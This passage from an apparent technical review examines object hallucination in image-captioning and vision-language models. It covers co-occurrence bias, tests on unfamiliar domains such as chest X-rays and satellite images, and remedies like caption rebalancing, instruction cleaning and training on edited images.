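For the first three models, the rate rose by about a third. New combinations may not account for the whole increase, because the two splits also differ in their training captions and test photographs. TopDown's CIDEr score fell from 107.6 to 89.8, so its captions got worse in general.

Neural Baby Talk's apparent improvement comes from data leakage, because its object detector had already been trained on the test images. The object combinations in those images were new only to the component that wrote the captions.

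The same leak is hard to avoid with a current vision-language model, because the training data for its encoder, the training data for its language model and its instruction data come from separate sources. A pair of objects is new to the model only if it is missing from all three, and few pairs are missing from web-scale data. Edited pictures, such as the bear on skis in the previous section, are therefore a more practical way to test new combinations than holding pairs out of the training data.

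### Whether errors follow the image or the text

Rohrbach and colleagues also wanted to know what the wrong words had in common. They trained two simpler models on MSCOCO and checked which of them would have made the same mistake:

- **Image consistency.** A classifier sees the image but no text, and gives a probability P(w | I) for each object word w. The score is the average of this probability over the words in question.
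- **Language consistency.** A small language model sees the preceding words but no image, and ranks the possible next words. The score is 1/R(w), where R(w) is the rank of the word that the captioning model chose.

In one example, a model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The classifier's top guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model ranked "fork" first, followed by "spoon" and "bowl", so the error has a language consistency of 1. A word ranked fourth would have scored 0.25.

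Rohrbach and colleagues applied the scores to TopDown and to four versions of it with parts removed. Errors from the versions that hallucinated least agreed more with the classifier, while errors from those that hallucinated most agreed more with the language model. On new combinations of objects, agreement with the classifier fell, and agreement with the language model was similar across all the versions. The researchers suggest that language heavily biases all the versions, and that this bias shows when objects no longer appear in their usual pairs.

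Image consistency is a probability, so the drop could also occur because the classifier itself is less confident in unusual scenes. High image consistency doesn't rule out co-occurrence bias either, since a classifier trained on MSCOCO can learn to output "fork" when it detects a table.

The idea still works for current vision-language models, with a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors in place of the image model and the answer the model gives without the image in place of the language model.

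### New object categories

To test new categories, Rohrbach and colleagues removed certain objects from the training set and used the ordinary test images, which still contained them. TopDown's CHAIR_S rose from 8.4% to 12.1%. This comparison is better controlled than the one for new combinations because the test images stayed the same, though the training set again differed.

However, the errors may be of a different kind. A model that never learned the word "zebra" might call a zebra a horse because the two look similar. That mistake is weak evidence of which objects the model expects to find together, but CHAIR counts the horse like any other absent object.

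Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of new categories in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*. They took captioning models pretrained on millions of image-text pairs, fine-tuned them on MSCOCO captions, and tested them on MSCOCO and NoCaps, a dataset whose images cover 600 object classes. To compute CHAIR on NoCaps, they merged these classes into 139 broader categories.

Some of the models had an additional reinforcement learning stage that rewarded captions with high CIDEr scores. The table shows CHAIR_S with and without this stage.

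| Model | Image-text pairs | CIDEr reward | MSCOCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | no | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | yes | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| OFA Large | 21 million | no | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| OFA Large | 21 million | yes | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| BLIP Base | 129 million | no | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| BLIP Large | 129 million | no | 8.8% | 10.5% |

The reward did far more harm on NoCaps than on MSCOCO. On NoCaps, it raised VinVL's CIDEr score from 83.1 to 87.5, but it also raised the share of captions that mention an absent object by half. For OFA, the reward lowered hallucination on MSCOCO and raised it on NoCaps, so a developer who tested OFA only on MSCOCO would have concluded that the reward helped.

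OFA's captions for a picture of a dresser give an example of the additional errors. Without the reward, the model wrote "A dresser with a bunch of drawers on it". With the reward, it added a mirror on top, which is common on dressers but was not in the picture.

### Whether more training data closes the gap

Training on more image-text pairs did not always mean a smaller rise in CHAIR_S on NoCaps. BLIP had twenty times as many pairs as VinVL, and its rate rose by 1.6 points, compared with VinVL's 11.2. But OFA had about a sixth as many pairs as BLIP (plus some data with only images or only text), and its rate rose by just 1.3 points.

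The models also differ in design. VinVL's language component receives only the regions that an object detector picks out, so it has no access to the rest of the image when the detector makes a mistake. Dai and colleagues compared eight image encoders, using the same text decoder for each. An encoder of VinVL's type and one from CLIP had nearly the same CHAIR_S on MSCOCO (12.9% and 13.2%), but on NoCaps the detector-based encoder scored 41.1% and the CLIP encoder 36.6%. The detector therefore seems to add a few percentage points to CHAIR_S on NoCaps, which is less than half of the difference between VinVL and BLIP.

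The change from 80 categories to 139 complicates comparison between the two datasets. With a longer list, CHAIR counts more absent objects but also more correct mentions, so the rate could rise or fall. Comparing models on NoCaps alone is safer because the same list applies to all of them. The size of BLIP Base's increase also depends on the version of CHAIR. Its CHAIR_S rose by less than a fifth, while its CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, rose by about a third (from 4.9% to 6.6%).

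The best evidence on the role of data comes from Dai and colleagues, who kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training before fine-tuning on MSCOCO. They used CC3M, which has three million image-text pairs from the web, and Visual Genome, which has fewer images but many short captions for each.

| Additional training | MSCOCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Matching images to captions (CC3M) | 11.7% | 33.8% |
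| Writing captions (CC3M) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Writing captions (Visual Genome) | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The model in the first row hallucinated in a third of its NoCaps captions, even though its CLIP encoder had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The training task affected this rate more than the amount of data did. Training on three million more pairs made no difference when the task was to match images to captions, but it more than halved the rate when the task was to write the captions.

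Training on Visual Genome may help partly because it leads the model to name fewer objects. After this training, the model mentioned 0.24 fewer objects per NoCaps caption, and the share of captions with an absent object fell by about 20 percentage points. If most of the omitted objects were false ones, the omissions could explain the whole improvement. For example, a model without this training described a printer as "A pair of scissors sitting on top of a piece of paper", while the model with it wrote "A large black machine". Training on CC3M seems to have taught the model more about the new objects, because it raised the model's CIDEr score on NoCaps from 59.8 to 92.1, compared with 62.8 after training on Visual Genome.

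NoCaps may not test a model like BLIP on unfamiliar objects. Its categories are new relative to MSCOCO, but many of them probably appear among BLIP's 129 million training pairs from the web. If so, the larger dataset made these objects familiar rather than making BLIP better at handling unfamiliar ones. That is useful in practice, but it is no reason to expect a small gap on images that are rare on the web.

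### Masking the object words

Dai and colleagues also proposed object-masked language modelling (ObjMLM), a training objective that hides every object word in a caption and has the model restore them from the image and the rest of the sentence. When they added it to caption writing on CC3M, CHAIR_S fell from 10.9% to 9.0% on MSCOCO, the relative reduction of 17.4% reported in their abstract. On NoCaps it fell from 14.5% to 13.1%, a relative reduction of about 10%. With Visual Genome in place of CC3M, the reduction was about 6% on both MSCOCO and NoCaps.

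Hiding a random 15% of words instead reduced CHAIR_S by only 1.7%, so the choice of words matters. But the list of words to hide came from the object categories of MSCOCO and NoCaps, which the two tests also score, so the gain could be smaller for objects outside those categories.

### Chest X-rays

An X-ray differs from a model's training images much more than a photograph of an unfamiliar object does. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) asked the same models direct questions about objects in MSCOCO photographs and about diseases in chest X-rays. The table shows the share of correct answers.

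| Model | Everyday photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5% | 59.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 84.6% | 56.3% |

The model that did best on photographs ranked third on X-rays, so scores on everyday images were a poor guide to choosing a model for X-rays. When a question assumed the disease was present, for instance by asking where in the lung it was, all four models scored between 49.6% and 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

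Finding pneumonia in an X-ray is harder than finding a car in a photograph, even for a person, so the drop reflects both the unfamiliar kind of image and the harder task. Seth and colleagues report that most models wrongly affirmed common chest diseases such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, which an accuracy near 50% doesn't show. This fits the previous section's finding that Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease when there was no image.

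These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the training data for newer models may include many more X-rays. A test could separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of a harder task by including questions that need no medical training, such as whether the X-ray shows a pacemaker or a necklace.

### Satellite images

Satellite images change the viewpoint and scale, and can remove details that distinguish one object from another. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues show typical errors. One model reported a swing-like structure with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where none was visible. Another answer left out vehicles entering a car park.

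Such errors are harder to measure because few satellite datasets have labels as complete as MSCOCO's. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) uses other AI models as judges. For GeoZero, a model built for remote sensing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview flagged hallucinations in 68.2% of the answers and GPT-5.2 flagged them in 49.6%. A correction method lowered the rate by 2.4 percentage points when Gemini was the judge and by 10.8 points when GPT-5.2 was.

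Both judges preferred the corrected model, so they may be adequate for ranking. But each judge is also a vision-language model working outside its usual domain, so it could make the same errors it is supposed to catch. Having a person check a sample of the answers would show which of the two rates is more accurate.

Most errors in that study concerned objects' identity or attributes, even in a version of the test that focused on the relevant region of the image. This makes distraction by the wider scene less likely to be the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the models misread the objects' appearance or relied on learned associations. The categories used for satellite images don't settle this either. *RSHallu* (2026), another benchmark, defines an existence hallucination as reporting an absent object or giving an object the wrong category, which groups co-occurrence errors and similarity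 errors together.

### Whether specialised training helps

The obvious remedy for an unfamiliar domain is to train the model on it. In the fork example, fine-tuning on tables from the new region should change the odds from 4:1 to something closer to 1:4, but only if the fine-tuning data have the same frequencies as the images the model will be used on. Medical training images taken from published cases, for instance, probably show disease far more often than images from a screening clinic.

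The best-known evidence against specialised models comes from medicine. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

The tasks in this comparison come from Med-HALT, a text-only test, so the results provide almost no evidence about images. Three tasks test whether the model can judge a suggested answer to a medical question, recognise when none of the options is right, or detect a nonsense question. The other four require the model to give the title or web address of a medical article. A separate part of the study used 20 hospital case reports that included images, but it tested only general models.

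The medical and general models differed in more than their training data. In the first version of the study, the medical models were fine-tuned versions of early LLaMA models, two of them with 13 billion parameters, while the general models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. The age and size of the LLaMA models could account for the entire gap.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, nevertheless applies the result to medical imaging. It argues that fine-tuning on narrow clinical data gives a model strong expectations about the domain, and that general models are better at recognising their own uncertainty. To rule out a difference in general ability, it cites accuracies of 88.7% for specialised models and 85.2% for general ones, which is not a significant difference. The explanation is plausible, and it is the same mechanism as the fork example. But a result from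 text tasks can't show that a model overrode what was in a scan. (The review also gives p < 0.001 for the gap in hallucination, where Kim and colleagues have p = 0.012.)

Two studies test specialised models on images. Seth and colleagues included LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, and found that it performed close to chance on chest X-rays, as the general models did. There was no sign that specialisation helped or harmed performance on this test.

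*Landsat30-AU* (2025) tested two remote-sensing models, EarthDial and RS-LLaVA, on captioning Australian images from the Landsat satellites and found "significant weaknesses" in both. General models were not reliably better. One general reasoning model hallucinated less despite writing longer captions, which averaged 155 words. Another, MiMo, averaged 168 words and did worst in its group, with about 62% of its captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image.

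The paper suggests that this happened because the specialised models had trained on a different kind of remote-sensing image. Each pixel in these Landsat images covers an area about 30 metres across, so they don't show the cars and houses visible in a sharp aerial photograph. "Satellite images" is too broad a description of a domain, because a model that specialises in one kind can still be outside its training domain on another.

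None of these studies compares a specialised model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, which is the comparison a developer needs. A useful study would test the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the test images would come from the hospital or satellite whose images the model will process in use. It would report both missed and hallucinated objects, since fine-tuning could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

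### Predicting the loss from the size of the shift

Testing every new domain is expensive, so it would help to predict the loss from how different the domain is. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derive a formal limit on it. They start from mutual information I, which measures how much one can learn about an answer from knowing the image and question. Their score for a model in a given domain is the effective mutual information,

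EMI = I(input; model's answer) − I(input; reference answer).

Subtracting the second term allows for the fact that good answers vary more in some domains than in others. The loss is the EMI in the training domain minus the EMI in the new one. If the right answer to any given input stays the same, and images and questions go together as before, then

loss ≤ Ĥ · (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4).

D_image and D_text are Jensen-Shannon divergences. They measure how much the distributions of images and questions differ between the two domains, and are 0 if the distributions are identical. Ĥ is the largest combined uncertainty of the reference answer and the model's answer for any input. Δ is an upper bound on how far the overall mix of the model's answers is from the mix of reference answers in the two domains.

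Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models under 61 shifts in their inputs, including blurred and frosted images, photographs unlike those in MSCOCO, misspelled questions, and translations into six languages. Larger shifts generally led to larger losses, and combining an image shift with a text shift caused larger losses than either alone. The correlation between the estimated loss and the estimated limit was 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones.

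The formula leaves out the kind of shift that matters most for co-occurrence bias. In the fork example, the same ambiguous photograph has a 57% chance of containing a fork in one region and 8% in the other, so the right answer to a given input does not stay the same. A more general theorem covers this case by adding several terms, including

4 · E[D_answer^(1/4)],

where D_answer is the divergence between the answer probabilities in the two domains for the same input, and E is the average over inputs. For photographs like the one in the example, D_answer is about 0.153, so this term alone is 4 × 0.153^(1/4) ≈ 2.5. But the mutual information for a yes-or-no answer can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which means that the loss can't exceed 1.39 under any circumstances. The theorem is correct here but rules nothing out.

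EMI also measures relevance rather than truth. A model that reports a fork whenever it detects a plate gives answers that depend entirely on the image, so it can score as well as one that detects forks. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture other qualities of an answer, and leave shifts that involve spurious correlations to future work.

The divergence between old and new images is still useful as a warning because a developer can estimate it without labels. It can detect changes such as blur, frost or a new type of camera. It will not help much in the fork example, because the photographs of tables in the two regions look nearly alike.

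### Using the frequencies of the new domain

The fork example also shows why a balanced test can miss a domain gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describing footage from a car has learned that junctions have traffic lights, and reports a light at 20% of the junctions that have none. In the city where it trained, 10% of junctions have no light, so it reports a nonexistent light at 2% of all junctions. In a rural district where 80% have none, it does so at 16%.

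| Per 1,000 junctions | City | Rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions without a light | 100 | 800 |
| False reports of a light | 20 | 160 |
| Rate among junctions without a light | 20% | 20% |

The number of false reports is eight times as high in the rural district, but the false-report rate among junctions without a light is unchanged. The model would get the same score in both places on a test like POPE, in which half of the objects asked about are always present. The developer would see the problem only by testing the model on a random sample of footage from the district, or by multiplying the rate by the number of junctions without a light.

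If the rate itself rises, something else has also changed. Suppose that at night the model reports a traffic light at 35% of the junctions without one. The model could be relying more on the association between junctions and traffic lights because the visual evidence is weaker, or it could be mistaking street lamps for traffic lights. Testing it on stretches of road without a junction helps to tell these causes apart, because street lamps should cause false reports there too, while the association with junctions should not.

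## Correcting the training data

If a model's errors follow the object statistics of its training data, a developer can change the data in three main ways and retrain the model.

| Correction | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Even out the object pairs | Counts of the pairs in the training data | The model will work where the usual pairs don't hold |
| Remove false statements | A way to check each statement against its image | Another model wrote the training answers without seeing the images |
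| Add examples that contradict the usual pairing | Real or edited images with checked labels | The model reports an expected object even when the image clearly lacks it |

Removing false statements carries the least risk, because a caption that mentions an absent fork is wrong in any domain. The other two corrections change the object frequencies the model learns, so their value depends on where people will use the model. In the fork example, giving a fork even odds of being present helped where forks are rare but did harm on scenes like those in the training data.

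### Replacing objects in captions

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tried to even out the object pairs in MSCOCO. They worked with captioning models of the kind that Rohrbach and colleagues had tested, and gave them a list of the objects in the picture as an additional input. The list was correct during training and came from an object detector at test time. They then altered captions as follows:

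1. Simplify the caption by removing the adjectives attached to objects. "A white plate next to a silver fork" becomes "A plate next to a fork".
2. Keep one object, oᵢ (the plate), and choose another, oⱼ (the fork), to replace.
3. Draw the replacement oₖ from a distribution P(oₖ | oᵢ).
4. Make the same replacement in the list of objects.

The picture itself doesn't change. During training, a coin flip decides whether the model gets the original caption or an altered one.

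Biten and colleagues compared three rules for the draw. With N for the number of object categories and Mᵢₖ for the number of times oᵢ and oₖ appear together, they are:

- **Uniform.** P(oₖ | oᵢ) = 1/N.
- **Inverse.** P(oₖ | oᵢ) ∝ 1/M̃ᵢₖ, where M̃ᵢₖ = Mᵢₖ / Σₖ Mᵢₖ.
- **Updated.** The same as the inverse rule, but after each draw Mᵢₖ goes up by 1 and Mᵢⱼ goes down by 1.

(The paper prints the inverse weights as if they were probabilities. They add up to more than 1, so one has to divide them by their sum.)

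In the small matrix used earlier, 320 captions mention a plate with a fork, 20 a plate with a laptop and 10 a plate with a cat. If these three objects are the only candidates, the uniform rule draws each a third of the time. The inverse weights are 1/320, 1/20 and 1/10, a ratio of 1 : 16 : 32, so the inverse rule draws a fork 2% of the time, a laptop 33% and a cat 65%. If it draws the cat, the caption becomes "A plate next to a cat", and "cat" replaces "fork" in the list. Under the updated rule, the counts for the next draw are 319, 20 and 11, which lowers the chance of another cat to 63%.

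The inverse rule can create a new bias. If it alters half of the 320 captions with a fork, about 104 of them get a cat, and the share of plate captions that mention a cat rises from 2.5% to about 29%. With 80 categories, the excess would spread over many rare partners, but the rule would still favour the rarest. The updated rule corrects for this as the counts change.

The table shows CHAIR_S for two models. UpDown is the model that Rohrbach and colleagues called TopDown, and AoA uses a newer architecture.

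| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Object list added as input | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Object list and uniform replacement | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Object list and inverse replacement | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Object list and updated matrix | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the gain came from the object list, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.2 points for UpDown and 2.0 of the 2.9 for AoA. When Biten and colleagues added a training stage that rewarded high CIDEr scores, rebalancing lowered UpDown's rate by only 0.1 points beyond the effect of the list. Rebalancing helped more when they supplied a correct list at test time, reducing CHAIR_S from 4.5% to 3.6% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 2.7% for AoA.

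That result fits how the altered examples train the model. In the plate example, the caption and the list both mention a cat while the picture still shows a fork, so the model has to follow the list and disregard the picture. Biten and colleagues blanked one input at a time and confirmed that rebalancing had improved the model's use of the list but not its use of the picture. Without the list, the model trained with the updated matrix had a CHAIR_S of 9.8%, slightly worse than the 9.2% of the model trained without replacements.

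A typical vision-language model does not receive such a list. If a developer replaced words only in the captions, the model would learn to report a cat where the picture shows a fork, so the developer would have to edit the picture too.

Absurd captions also cause problems. In one of the paper's examples, a person playing with a dog becomes "a fork is playing with a dog". Without the simplification step, "cute little boy" can become "cute little broccoli" and later "cute little clock", and the model may learn to associate the adjectives with the replacements. With the updated matrix, CHAIR_S was 5.9% with simplification and 6.5% without it, and the unsimplified version was no better than adding the list alone.

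### Cleaning generated instructions

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, examined the 158,000 examples that a text-only version of GPT-4 had written for LLaVA from captions and object locations. They estimated that 28.1% of the sentences mentioned an absent object. Their cleaning procedure has five steps:

1. Split each answer into small claims about objects, attributes and relations.
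2. Have ChatGPT write a question for each claim.
3. Have three vision-language models answer the question from the image.
4. Score how well each reply agrees with the claim, and average the three scores.
5. If the average is below 0.5, have ChatGPT remove the claim and repair the sentence.

This reduced the share of sentences with an absent object to 8.3%. Both figures rely on labels from an object detector, so they include the detector's mistakes. The procedure is also likely to miss some of the errors that matter most here. If two of the three models report a fork because they detect a plate, the average can stay above 0.5 and the false fork remains. One of the three was InstructBLIP, which often made this kind of error on POPE.

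Yu and colleagues then added counterfactual examples. For a hallucinated object o, they look for scenes where o rarely appears but would not be absurd. Let o\* be the object that most often accompanies o, and n\* their count together. For each other object oᵢ, nᵢ is its count with o and mᵢ its count with o\*. The score is

Sᵢ = [n\* / max(nᵢ, 1)] × [mᵢ / n\*],

where the first factor can't fall below 1 and the second can't exceed 1. When neither limit applies and nᵢ is at least 1, n\* cancels and the score is mᵢ/nᵢ. For a hallucinated fork, o\* is the plate. A laptop scores 20/15 ≈ 1.33 and a cat 10/8 = 1.25, so the procedure inserts a fork into a picture with a laptop and adds the sentence "There is also a fork in the image."

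Adding pictures of forks without plates makes forks less specific to plates, but it adds no pictures of plates without forks, so P(fork | plate) stays at 80%. It also makes forks more common overall. The cleaning step addresses the original error more directly because it removes false mentions of forks from descriptions of plates.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each version of the data and had them describe 500 new images. The table shows the share of sentences that name an object that is not in the image.

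| Instruction data | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's original data | 35.0% | 32.6% |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9% | 30.8% |
| LLaVA's data, cleaned | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| LLaVA's data, cleaned, with counterfactual examples | 16.6% | 19.3% |

Cleaning produced about four fifths of the total improvement in both models. The counterfactual examples added about 3 points more.

### Asking about absent objects

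LRV-Instruction, the second dataset in the table, addresses the tendency of early models to answer "yes" to almost everything. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how GPT-4 wrote the dataset's instructions from Visual Genome annotations. Some instructions are ordinary requests, while others mention an object that isn't in the image, give an object in the image the wrong attributes, or contain false knowledge. For a photograph of a plate, an instruction might ask about a fork that isn't there, and the correct response would say that there is no fork.

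In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, LRV-Instruction lowered MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate by 10 points but mPLUG-Owl's by less than 2. Both models got more attributes wrong than with LLaVA's original data, and MiniGPT-4's share of false attributes rose from 10.1% to 13.6%. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the descriptions as less detailed. Yu and colleagues developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

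The choice of absent objects matters as much as their number. A model can easily tell that a picture of a plate contains no elephant, so a question about an elephant does little to teach it not to assume there is a fork. The useful questions are about objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture, as in POPE's adversarial setting.

Such training can replace a habit of answering "yes" with a habit of answering "no". *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) attributes LRV-Instruction's success to models learning to respond "No" to misleading instructions. But if every fork question in the new data is about an absent fork, the model can answer them all correctly without using the image. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that LRV-Instruction mixes positive and negative instructions. Each pair of objects also needs this mix. With the counts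 in the small matrix, a developer could use all 80 examples of a plate without a fork and 80 of the 320 with one, so that neither the plate nor the word "fork" predicts the answer. After training, the developer should check how many present objects the model misses.

### Rebalancing rare concepts

Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, rebalanced LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples without focusing on hallucination. They counted nouns, objects, pairs of objects and forms of question. For an entity e that occurs in Nₑ examples, the chance of passing the selection is

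Pₑ = τ / Nₑ,

where τ is a threshold for each kind of entity (24 for pairs). The procedure keeps an example if enough of its entities pass. A pair found in 2,400 examples has a 1% chance, so examples with common contents tend to drop out. A pair found in only 6 examples has P = 4, and values of 1 or more determine how many new examples to create. The number is √P, rounded down, with a maximum of 2. An image generator restyles the picture, a captioning model describes it, and a language model turns the caption into a dialogue.

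Selection reduced the data to 581,000 examples, and adding synthetic examples brought the total back to 665,000. Song and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 4.36% over eleven benchmarks. More than a third of the gain in points comes from SEED-Bench-2, a general test on which the score rose from 48.7 to 57.4. Elsewhere, however, the paper lists the untreated model's score on what appears to be the same test as 57.2. With that baseline, the average gain on the ten benchmarks scored out of 100 falls from 2.3 points to 1.4.

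On POPE, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 87.4%. One likely reason for the small change is that POPE asks about common objects, while the method mainly adds rare ones. Removing examples with common contents can also remove plates with and without forks at similar rates, which leaves P(fork | plate) nearly unchanged. The method may help a model recognise unusual objects, but there is little evidence that it reduces co-occurrence errors.

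### Training on edited images

Image editors can now do what Biten and colleagues could not, which is to change the picture along with the text. The most informative study of this is by Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, because it tests a recent model and separates the effects of the edits from those of the rest of the training. It uses the model's own errors to decide what to edit:

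1. Sample many answers to a question about an image, and add other possible answers by listing alternative colours, counts, positions and so on.
2. Keep the wrong answers to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Edit the image as little as possible so that a wrong answer becomes right. If the model reports a fork beside a plate, add a fork.
4. Have another vision-language model check the result. In the strictest check, it answers the question without knowing the intended answer.
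5. Have a person approve the edit.

The result was 28,960 approved edits for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. In training, the model has to match each answer to its image. The score S(I, a) is the average log-probability of the words in answer a, given image I. One part of the loss compares different answers for the same image, and another compares different images for the same answer. The comparison between images is useful against a language prior. If the score were simply visual evidence v plus a prior b for the word "fork", then

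S(with fork, "fork") − S(without fork, "fork") = v(with fork) − v(without fork),

because b cancels. The model can improve this difference only by responding more strongly to the image. The comparison between answers still has to correct the prior itself.

The table shows CHAIR_S and the accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and errors driven by language.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | CHAIR_S | HallusionBench |
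|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.3% | 71.0% |
| Original images only | 11.0% | 61.8% |
| Edits not guided by the model's errors | 8.0% | 69.4% |
| Edits based on errors the model made | 13.3% | 73.9% |
| Edits based on errors it made or was likely to make | 8.7% | 78.2% |

Training on the original images alone produced almost nine tenths of the drop in CHAIR_S, but it also lowered the HallusionBench score by 9 points. The edits therefore did more to prevent damage to other abilities than to reduce hallucinated objects in captions. Some of the drop in CHAIR_S may also come from shorter captions, since training on answers to specific questions could make a model write less.

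Cui and colleagues also trained three other models on the edits made for Qwen3.5-9B. CHAIR_S fell by only 1.7 to 2.3 points. Two of the models started at 13.3% and had less room to improve, but Gemma-4-E4B started at 20.3% and improved by only 1.7 points. This supports the view that edits work best when they target a model's own errors.

Removing an object is a more direct test of co-occurrence bias than adding one. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked typical objects in photographs, such as a sink in a bathroom, and had the model describe each picture ten times. They kept the pictures for which at least five descriptions still mentioned the object and used them for preference training, in which the model learns to favour a correct sentence over a false one. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. SENTINEL, an earlier method that compares sentences in a similar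 way, had already reached 5.5%, so most of the improvement on ordinary photographs didn't require the masked images.

Training on the masked images made more difference in scenes that lacked an expected object. The masked object appeared in 68.6% of the original model's descriptions, 38.8% of the SENTINEL version's and 18.8% of the new version's. The training and test images came from different datasets but had been masked in the same way, so the model may partly have learned not to treat a masked area as an object.

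Edited images can give away the answer in the same way if only the unusual examples look artificial. To prevent this, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) ran its ordinary examples through the same image model as its counterfactual ones. It also reports that many counterfactual images failed its checks, which is consistent with image generators tending to produce familiar scenes. The most unusual combinations may therefore be the hardest to generate.

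Training on pairs of images can also make a model too cautious. In a variant of their method, Yang and colleagues lowered the probability of the original description when the object was masked. If the description mentions a plate, a knife and a fork, and only the fork is masked, this also penalises mentions of the plate and the knife. The variant reduced CHAIR_S to 1.5%, but accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to shorter answers and less useful background knowledge being retained.

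Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, train a model on how its answer should change between two pictures, instead of applying a blanket penalty. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given a hint about the answer. It supplies target probabilities for both pictures and for the change between them. Any preference that adds the same amount to a word's score in both pictures cancels out of the change. On held-out pairs, accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 47.6% to 65.8%. Training with the same kind of teacher but without the comparison gave 60.6%, so the comparison contributed about 5 points.

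Editing is feasible at this scale. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) measured about 14 seconds per image on one GPU. At that speed, 28,960 edits would take just under five days, not counting time for failed edits and human checks.

### Whether more data would be enough

All these methods assume that the data need correcting. Biten and colleagues wrote that hallucination "cannot be corrected by collecting even more data from the same biased world", but they called this obvious and did not test it.

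More data won't correct the error when a photograph is ambiguous. If forks accompany 80% of plates, a larger sample will only confirm the 4:1 odds of a fork. But more data can also teach a model to recognise objects better. Suppose a photograph shows no fork, and the model judges the visual evidence at the edge of the table to be three times likelier without one. The odds of a fork are 4:1 × 1:3 = 4:3, so the model wrongly outputs "fork". If better recognition raises that factor from three to 20, the odds fall to 4:1 × 1:20 = 1:5, a probability of 17%, and the model correctly outputs "no fork" with its bias unchanged.

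Later results suggest that this does happen. Dai and colleagues found that training on captions for more web images reduced hallucination on NoCaps, and Hsu and colleagues found far fewer false claims in newer models' captions than in LLaVA-1.5's. Neither result isolates the effect of the amount of data, because web images have different object statistics from MSCOCO and newer models also differ in design and training.

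The bias persists even in the newer models that Khayatan and colleagues tested, which were worse at rejecting absent objects that would be expected in the scene than absent objects unrelated to it. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily reduce the bias either. On Yang and colleagues' masked photographs, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 mentioned the missing object about as often as the 7-billion version (67.9% versus 68.6%), and it wrongly answered "yes" more often when asked directly whether the object was there (69.5% versus 52.2%). These rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because Yang and colleagues selected the photographs for having misled several models.

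Correcting the instruction data may also leave older associations in place, because instruction tuning is only a small part of training in recipes such as that of *VIVAS*. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that when images contained a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, a model often reported the missing objects. It attributes the errors to text pretraining, although the same objects also appear with tables in pictures. The paper reduced the errors by removing certain components from the model's internal vectors, without changing the training data.

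## Retraining or editing the model

A developer can also change the model itself, either because the training data are inaccessible or because old associations persist even after correcting the data. Where to intervene depends on where the bias is located, and researchers disagree about where that is.

| Supposed location | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | The layer scores absent companions highly, although the vectors it receives show what is in the image | Lower the probability of hallucinated phrases by retraining this layer alone |
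| Connector and final layer | Objects that often appear together have similar vectors | Add modules meant to separate them |
| Space shared by image and text vectors | Image vectors are too similar to caption vectors | Remove the directions that all captions have in common |

Preference training uses pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to adjust whichever trainable weights help the model distinguish the two. This doesn't require assuming where in the model hallucinations arise.

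### Unlearning in the output layer

Li and colleagues (2025) place the bias in the output layer. They began by asking how well models handle pictures from their own training data, and built a benchmark, POPEv2, to find out:

1. Draw 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set, which many models learned from.
2. In each one, pick an object that covers 5% to 25% of the picture. If several qualify, take the one that the benchmark has used least so far.
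3. Cover the object's bounding box with a black rectangle, and have a person check that the object is no longer visible.
4. Ask "Is there a laptop in the image?" (or whatever the object is) about both versions.

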